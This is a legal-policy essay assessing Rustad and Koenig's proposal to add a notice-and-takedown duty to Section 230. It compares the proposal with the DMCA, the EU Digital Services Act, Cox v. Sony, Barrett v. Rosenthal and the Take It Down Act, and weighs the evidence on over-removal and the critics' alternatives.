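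Both models provide defences to liability. Rustad and Koenig describe the Directive as imposing "an affirmative duty" to take material down, but they also quote the commentator Pablo Baistrocchi, who explains that it only exempts services from liability. National law determines the liability of a service that does not qualify for the exemption. The DMCA works the same way, so it gives a service a reason to remove material only if copyright law would otherwise make the service liable.

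### The Digital Services Act and Cox v. Sony

The European model has since gained much of the procedure that Rustad and Koenig found missing. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which replaced the Directive's liability rules and has applied in full since February 2024. It keeps the exemptions and the ban on general monitoring duties. Hosts must now provide an electronic way to report illegal content and must give posters reasons for removals. All but the smallest online platforms must also offer an internal appeal, deal with independent out-of-court dispute bodies, and temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. These safeguards are cheaper to use than a federal hearing and milder than punitive damages.

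*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) weakened the American model. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-step policy of warnings and suspensions. According to Ochoa, it cut off only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Courts held that Cox had forfeited the safe harbor because it had no reasonable policy for removing repeat infringers, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

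The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict on March 25, 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the service encouraged infringement or that it offered something "tailored" to infringement. Knowing that particular customers infringe is not enough. Sony objected that the safe harbors would then have no purpose, and Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates defences. The athletes in *Doe v. GTE* had faced the same difficulty, because a company that is not liable in the first place does not need a defence.

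Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence" because access providers would no longer have much reason to act against infringers. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that Congress could respond by making some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory. Cotropia and Gibson's *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026) rejects Sotomayor's criticism, arguing that Congress meant the safe harbors to protect services while courts worked out the law of liability, not to define that liability.

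The effect of *Cox* on hosts, which matter most to Rustad and Koenig's proposal, is less certain. Access providers such as Cox never had to follow the takedown procedure, because they store nothing they could take down. A site such as YouTube stores its users' material, and before *Cox* it risked liability if it ignored a specific notice. Cotropia and Gibson expect that hosts will now argue that even specific notice does not prove intent.

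One trial court has already resisted that argument. On March 31, 2026, a federal judge in California allowed a photographer's company, Michael Grecco Productions, to proceed against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 takedown notices. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* reports that the judge distinguished the two companies because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The judge also treated Twitter's alleged inaction after notice as direct infringement. *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that this theory avoids the Supreme Court's limits on liability for what others do. If higher courts accept it, ignoring a notice could itself be copyright infringement, much as Rustad and Koenig wanted it to be a tort.

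Rustad and Koenig called the DMCA "an excellent blueprint". This was reasonable in 2005, because appeals courts then accepted that a service could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. After *Cox*, Congress would have to write the liability into the statute to achieve their result, rather than rely on a conditional defence.

### Actual notice and Blumenthal v. Drudge

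Rustad and Koenig reject constructive notice for their rule because a company that is liable for what it should have known must, in effect, check everything. Their rule is therefore narrower than the common-law distributor liability they say they want to restore, under which a bookseller is liable if it had reason to know of a libel. Yet they rely on constructive notice when they discuss *Blumenthal v. Drudge*.

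Matt Drudge, whose column AOL paid for and carried, had falsely reported that the White House aide Sidney Blumenthal had a "spousal abuse past". Rustad and Koenig argue that AOL should have been liable as a distributor because it knew it had hired a gossip columnist and so had constructive knowledge that the column was defamatory. They concede in a footnote that AOL may not have had actual knowledge, and they report that AOL and Drudge promptly published a retraction. AOL would therefore probably have escaped liability under the rule they propose.

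They have a better argument that AOL may have helped to create the column, because it had the right to demand changes. The proposed rule withholds protection from a company that helps to create content, as Section 230 already did. But this argument depends on AOL's part in producing the column, not on whether it had notice.

*Ramey v. Darkside Productions* (2004) is a better example of the gap Rustad and Koenig wanted to close. An adult website ran an advertisement, supplied by a customer, that used explicit photographs of a dancer without her permission. They report that the site won under Section 230 even though it had actual notice that the photographs were unauthorised.

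An intermediary that receives a complaint learns that someone objects to a statement, but not whether the statement is false. Rustad and Koenig expect most complaints to concern obvious wrongs, such as fraud, that need no hearing. But defamation made up a quarter of the tort victories in their survey, and a host can rarely judge from a complaint whether an accusation against a doctor or a builder is true. The main objection to rules of this kind is that the host may then remove lawful criticism to be safe. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem by treating a host as having knowledge from a complaint only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

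### The burden on the federal courts

Edward Harrington, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, read a draft of the article and warned in October 2004 that the proposed hearings might overload already busy courts. Rustad and Koenig replied that a search of a legal database in January 2005 had found only five decisions discussing the DMCA's takedown procedures, more than six years after Congress passed the act.

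That figure is weak evidence for Rustad and Koenig's proposal. Five decisions could represent many more disputes, because many lawsuits settle or end without a written opinion that a database would include. The DMCA covers only copyright, while the new rule would add libel, fraud, invasions of privacy and crimes. They themselves report that one agent for the record industry had already sent Pacific Bell's internet companies more than 16,700 notices in 2002. Few such notices lead to a hearing, but the prospect of punitive damages would give more posters a reason to seek one.

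The new cases would also be harder for federal judges. Copyright is federal law, but libel and privacy are mostly governed by state law, which varies. Rustad and Koenig acknowledge that their procedure appears to "federalize tort law for cyberspace", and suggest that federal courts could send some questions to a state's highest court. That would slow a procedure meant to correct mistaken removals promptly.

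If few posters did sue, it might be because they could not afford to. If a host removed a hobbyist's criticism of a local builder, the hobbyist could ask the host to restore it, but if the builder persisted, the hobbyist would have to hire a lawyer and go to federal court over a posting that earns no money. The builder might also be what Galanter calls a one-shotter, but a company that sends thousands of complaints would have all the advantages of his repeat player.

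## The case for immunity and the response to the article

Rustad and Koenig wanted Congress to amend Section 230, but they hoped a court would act first. The Supreme Court of California had agreed to review *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, and they thought the case might prove a "bellwether decision" that restored distributor liability. They conceded that earlier rulings had tended to go the other way.

### Barrett v. Rosenthal

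Stephen Barrett and Terry Polevoy, two doctors, ran websites that attacked what they considered health fraud. Ilena Rosenthal, who promoted alternative medicine, posted an article by Tim Bolen on two internet newsgroups. The article accused Polevoy of stalking a Canadian radio producer. The doctors sued, alleging that Rosenthal kept republishing such messages after Barrett warned her that they were false. The trial court dismissed the suit. It found that the stalking accusation was the only statement that could support a libel claim, and that Section 230 protected Rosenthal because Bolen had written it.

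In 2004 the state's Court of Appeal revived Polevoy's claim, holding that Section 230 had left distributor liability in place. The court found "publisher" ambiguous, since lawyers use it both for newspapers and for everyone who passes a statement on, and it declined to read an ambiguous term as abolishing an old common-law rule. It also relied on Christopher Cox, who apparently had the narrower meaning in mind when he told the House that CompuServe escaped liability because it "was not the publisher or editor" of the material. Finally, the judges doubted that a law meant to encourage moderation would protect services that ignored complaints.

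In November 2006 the Supreme Court of California reversed that ruling in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*. The justices reasoned that lawyers already call distributors "secondary publishers", so Congress had no need to mention them separately. They also thought Cox was unlikely to have meant to leave CompuServe exposed to liability, since he had named it among the companies he wanted to encourage. They cited a 2002 report by a House committee, of which Cox was a member, saying that courts had "correctly interpreted" Section 230 in cases such as *Zeran*. They admitted that statements made after a law is passed usually carry little weight, but made an exception because the committee was extending the same immunity to a new internet domain for children.

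Both courts drew on the DMCA and reached opposite conclusions. The Court of Appeal reasoned that Congress had not written any rules about notice into Section 230 and so had left the common law alone. The Supreme Court replied that Congress clearly knew how to create liability on notice and had chosen not to do so in Section 230. It also noted that Congress had not responded to a federal appeals court's 2003 suggestion that it add notice, takedown and put-back procedures to the section. Rustad and Koenig proposed essentially the same thing two years after that suggestion.

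The justices also thought it incongruous to protect publishers, who have more responsibility for what they print, while exposing distributors to liability. This argument is weak because the reading Rustad and Koenig favoured would bar courts from treating any service as the publisher of other people's content. Every service with notice would therefore face the same distributor standard.

Rosenthal's case was also a poor test of Rustad and Koenig's proposal. They described the defendant as an ISP, but Rosenthal was an individual who had no part in running the newsgroups. The court acknowledged that individuals do not face as many postings as a company does and are more likely to spread a libel out of malice. It protected her anyway because Section 230 covers any "provider or user" equally. The court called some consequences of the immunity "troubling" but left it to Congress to address them.

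Goldman (2006) welcomed the decision in a blog post published the same day, *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, and noted that the ruling agreed with the vast majority of other courts. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Justice Carlos Moreno wrote separately to stress that he thought a distributor who conspired with a libel's author could still be liable.

### How well established was distributor liability?

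In *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law*, Skorup and Huddleston dispute Rustad and Koenig's account of the common law that *Zeran* displaced. They argue that American courts had been narrowing the liability of publishers, republishers and distributors for decades before *Cubby*, and that Section 230 codified a rule that judges would probably have reached anyway.

Their history makes Section 230 look less like a break with the past. But they are guessing about what judges would have done, and courts can narrow a rule without abolishing it. CompuServe won *Cubby* because it did not know about the statements. Even the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that defends the immunity, says the decision in effect created a notice-and-takedown regime, since a distributor that ignored a complaint could be liable.

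The dispute over what Congress meant in 1996 matters mainly to libel victims such as Zeran and Polevoy, because a defrauded buyer would need the law to recognize a new duty under any reading.

### Notice and lawful speech

In *Zeran*, Judge Wilkinson gave several reasons why liability on notice would damage online speech. After each complaint, a service would have to investigate the facts, judge whether the statement was defamatory and decide whether to keep it. It could be liable for keeping the message but not for removing it, so removal would be the safe choice. A service that screened its own pages would find more doubtful material and increase its liability, so it would stop screening. Anyone who disliked a posting could also claim, at no cost, that it was libellous.

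The Supreme Court of California agreed and called the last danger a "heckler's veto". It said a reviewer would face questions such as whether the statement is true, whether it asserts a fact or is only a figure of speech, whether a legal privilege covers it, and whether it concerns a public figure.

Rustad and Koenig objected that no empirical research supported Wilkinson's fear, and that distributor liability had never produced a flood of claims in centuries of common law. The comparison with bookshops is not very reassuring, because a bookshop stocks a limited number of titles, most of which a publisher has checked, while Prodigy was already receiving more messages in 1995 than its staff could read. Rustad and Koenig were right about the lack of research, though. The California justices could say only that their prediction was no more speculative than the critics' belief that a service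 would lose its reputation if it removed too much.

Rustad and Koenig's article itself reports a small test that supports Wilkinson. A Dutch civil rights group opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a text from 1871 that was clearly out of copyright. It then e-mailed each provider, posing as the copyright owner and demanding removal. Seven of the ten took the text down, sometimes within hours and without telling the account holder. Ten providers are too few to establish a general rate, but this complaint was very easy to check, and a provider that did not check the text's date is unlikely to investigate whether a builder cheated a customer.

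They also cite American examples from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In one, a pornography website demanded the identities of alleged infringers at 59 internet addresses, then dropped the demand when Pacific Bell said it would fight.

In a later, larger study of copyright notices, Jennifer Urban of the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues examined a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the work that the complainant claimed to own, and about 28% raised other questions about their validity. Some of the doubtful requests may have been justified, and the figures do not show how many requests led to removals. Still, they suggest that a system handling millions of notices will receive many bad ones even if most are valid.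 Libel complaints would probably be worse, because a reviewer can compare a film with a copy of it but has no equally simple way to check a libel claim.

Rustad and Koenig rely on the penalties they propose for bad-faith complaints to prevent such abuse. These might have deterred an impostor like the one in the Dutch test, if someone could trace the complaint. They would not deter a restaurant owner who sincerely but wrongly believes that a harsh review is libellous.

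The penalties also leave the service's own incentives largely unchanged. Suppose a host thinks a complaint has a 5% chance of being right, and would owe $20,000 for leaving the posting up if it were. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $1,000, far more than a single posting is likely to earn. The host will therefore remove the posting unless wrongful removal is also expensive. Rustad and Koenig would make hosts liable for wrongful removal only in narrow circumstances, such as proven bad faith. Their procedure for putting material back would correct some mistakes, but only if the poster used it.

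Rustad and Koenig's insistence on actual notice answers part of Wilkinson's second objection. The Cato Institute argues that *Cubby* rewarded services for remaining ignorant of their content. Counting only formal complaints as notice would remove that reward, because a service could screen its pages without increasing its liability. But in their main text, Rustad and Koenig count knowledge from any source, so a moderator who noticed a suspicious advertisement would put the company on notice.

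### The Take It Down Act

Congress has since adopted notice and takedown for one kind of content. The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. It also requires platforms that carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a procedure for handling requests. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. The act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests.

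The act gives posters less protection than Rustad and Koenig proposed. It has no procedure for restoring an image and no specific penalty for a false complaint, and it protects a platform from liability for removing lawful material in good faith. These terms and the short deadline make removal the easy choice for platforms. But the act covers a much narrower class of material than libel or fraud. A reviewer can usually see that an image is intimate, though not whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

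The duty to remove images has applied for less than seven months, which is too short to judge how many lawful images platforms take down. The act also would not have given the college athletes in *Doe v. GTE* the damages they sought in court, because it does not make companies that fail to remove images liable for damages.

### Notice or reasonable care

Other critics of the immunity doubt that liability should depend on a complaint. The law professor Danielle Citron would require platforms to take reasonable steps against certain serious abuses, instead of waiting for a complaint about each posting. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* also calls for a duty of care, requiring platforms to adopt reasonable practices for moderating illegal or tortious content.

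The first buyer to lose a deposit over the Porsche advertisement has no claim under Rustad and Koenig's rule. Under a duty of care, that buyer might recover the money if a court found that Yahoo should have verified its sellers or noticed that several of them were telling similar stories. A duty of care would also apply to a service that answers every complaint but does nothing about the conditions that keep causing them.

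A reasonableness standard creates uncertainty, and Enrique Armijo, another law professor, objects to using it to regulate speech. A platform that cannot predict what a jury will consider reasonable has a motive to remove more than the law requires, and small companies are least able to pay for a court case to find out. The International Center for Law & Economics would reduce this risk with a regulator to oversee the duty, a safe harbor for companies that comply, and changes to court procedure. That may be workable, but it is a much larger project than Rustad and Koenig's rule, under which a company knows which posting to examine and the victim is responsible for enforcement.

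Some courts have looked instead at the company's own part in a transaction. Rustad and Koenig discussed one such case, *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), in their 2023 paper *The Case for a CDA Section 230 Notice-and-Takedown Duty*. Oberdorf had bought a dog collar from another company through Amazon. The collar failed, and the leash recoiled and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that Amazon was itself a seller under Pennsylvania law, and that Section 230 barred only the claim that it had failed to warn her. The judges reasoned, much as Rustad and Koenig had in 2005, that Amazon was the only party left to sue, could remove dangerous products, and could spread the cost through its fees. The court vacated the opinion later that year to rehear the case, so the ruling was no longer precedent. But a federal court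 in Wisconsin had reached a similar result in a case about a faulty bath tap adapter that flooded a house.

### How absolute was the immunity?

Rustad and Koenig call the immunity "absolute" and the internet a "liability-free" zone. Ardia (2010), in *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, tested such descriptions against the first thirteen years of Section 230 rulings. He found that more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defence, and that courts took nearly a year on average to rule on it. The immunity was therefore incomplete, and companies that relied on it still had to pay to defend themselves.

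A claim that survives the defence can still fail, as the athletes' claims did in *Doe v. GTE* because GTE owed them no duty, so Ardia's result does not show that a third of the plaintiffs won. Court rulings also omit people who never sued because a lawyer told them that Section 230 made suing pointless. Rustad and Koenig's complaint is strongest for that group, which neither their own count of victories nor Ardia's study could measure.

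The Internet Association, a trade group for online companies, later reviewed more than 500 rulings. In *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases*, Goldman quotes its finding that the immunity had protected football parents, local newspapers and discussion boards for nurses and police officers. The association had an obvious interest in choosing sympathetic examples. Even so, the examples show that a rule aimed at AOL and Yahoo would also have applied to a volunteer running a message board, a drawback Rustad and Koenig barely considered in 2005.

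### The 2023 restatement

The 2023 article, published in the Nevada Law Journal, addressed that problem by limiting the duty to the largest companies. It kept the core of the original proposal but changed several terms.

| | 2005 proposal | 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Any intermediary with actual notice | Very large "gatekeepers" such as Google and Facebook |
| Who gives notice | A complainant, or possibly any source | The direct victim, in writing or digitally, or a court or regulator |
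| What the complainant affirms | That the facts are accurate, under penalty of perjury | A good-faith belief that the content is tortious |
| Speech on matters of public concern | No special rule | Exempt |
| Punitive damages for complainants | In serious cases of bad faith | For repeated frivolous demands |

The size limit exempts the volunteer but also some of the worst offenders. The adult website in *Ramey v. Darkside Productions*, which Rustad and Koenig used in 2005 as an example of a "feral" ISP, would almost certainly fall below the new threshold. The threshold is also unclear. The article's comparison table sets it at 50 million American users, while a note to the table gives 100 million. The table also requires annual revenue of 65 million euros, supposedly following the European Union's Digital Markets Act, but elsewhere the article gives that act's revenue threshold as 6.5 billion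 euros.

The exemption for speech on matters of public concern is a serious attempt to answer Wilkinson. Rustad and Koenig illustrate it with the case of John Higgins, a college basketball referee who received death threats after Kentucky lost an important game in 2017. He sued a radio station that had discussed his refereeing at length and broadcast fans' attacks on his business. A federal court dismissed the suit because the First Amendment protected the discussion.

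But under a takedown rule, the platform would be the first to decide what counts as public concern. Rustad and Koenig want platforms to remove false claims about COVID-19 cures, for example, yet the treatment of a pandemic disease is plainly a matter of public concern. A court might allow the removal of a fraudulent advertisement and protect a mistaken opinion, but a moderator would often struggle to tell them apart.

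The article is also inconsistent about notice. Its section on notice rejects the "red flag" test, under which a company must act when a violation is apparent even if nobody has complained. But its conclusion requires a gatekeeper to act when it is "aware of facts or circumstances" that make a violation apparent, which is the same test. The change in what complainants must affirm also weakens a safeguard, since a person can believe something in good faith and be wrong.

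### Other scholars and Congress

Citations to the 2005 article are poor evidence of support for its rule. For example, Jay Kesan and Carol Hayes cite it in a 2019 article on liability for data breaches, which concerns companies' failure to protect the data they hold rather than their response to complaints about users' postings. In 2023 Rustad and Koenig quoted their own 2005 article for its claim that intermediaries are usually best placed to limit the damage.

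Notice and takedown has found support elsewhere. Brookings' *Back to the Future for Section 230 Reform* suggests that the approach, which the courts rejected in 1997, "might be worth reconsidering" and could appeal to both parties. There are many other proposals. *Proposals to Reform Section 230* (2021), a survey by the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists notice and takedown alongside outright repeal, exceptions based on a company's size, and immunity that companies must earn by meeting conditions. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* suggests that courts read the immunity narrowly so that large technology companies would lobby Congress to clarify it.

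Congress has not added a general notice-and-takedown rule to Section 230. A 2018 law known as FOSTA removed the immunity for certain sex-trafficking claims, but the exception depends on the kind of wrong, not on whether anyone has complained. In 2020 Congress had before it more than twenty proposals to cut back or abolish the immunity. Members of both parties agreed that the law should change but disagreed about how, as many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more, while many Republicans accused them of removing too much. Reason's *The Worst Section 230 Bill Yet* reported on a later bipartisan draft that, instead of resolving this disagreement, would have ended Section 230 altogether after December 31, 2025. Congress did not enact it by that date.
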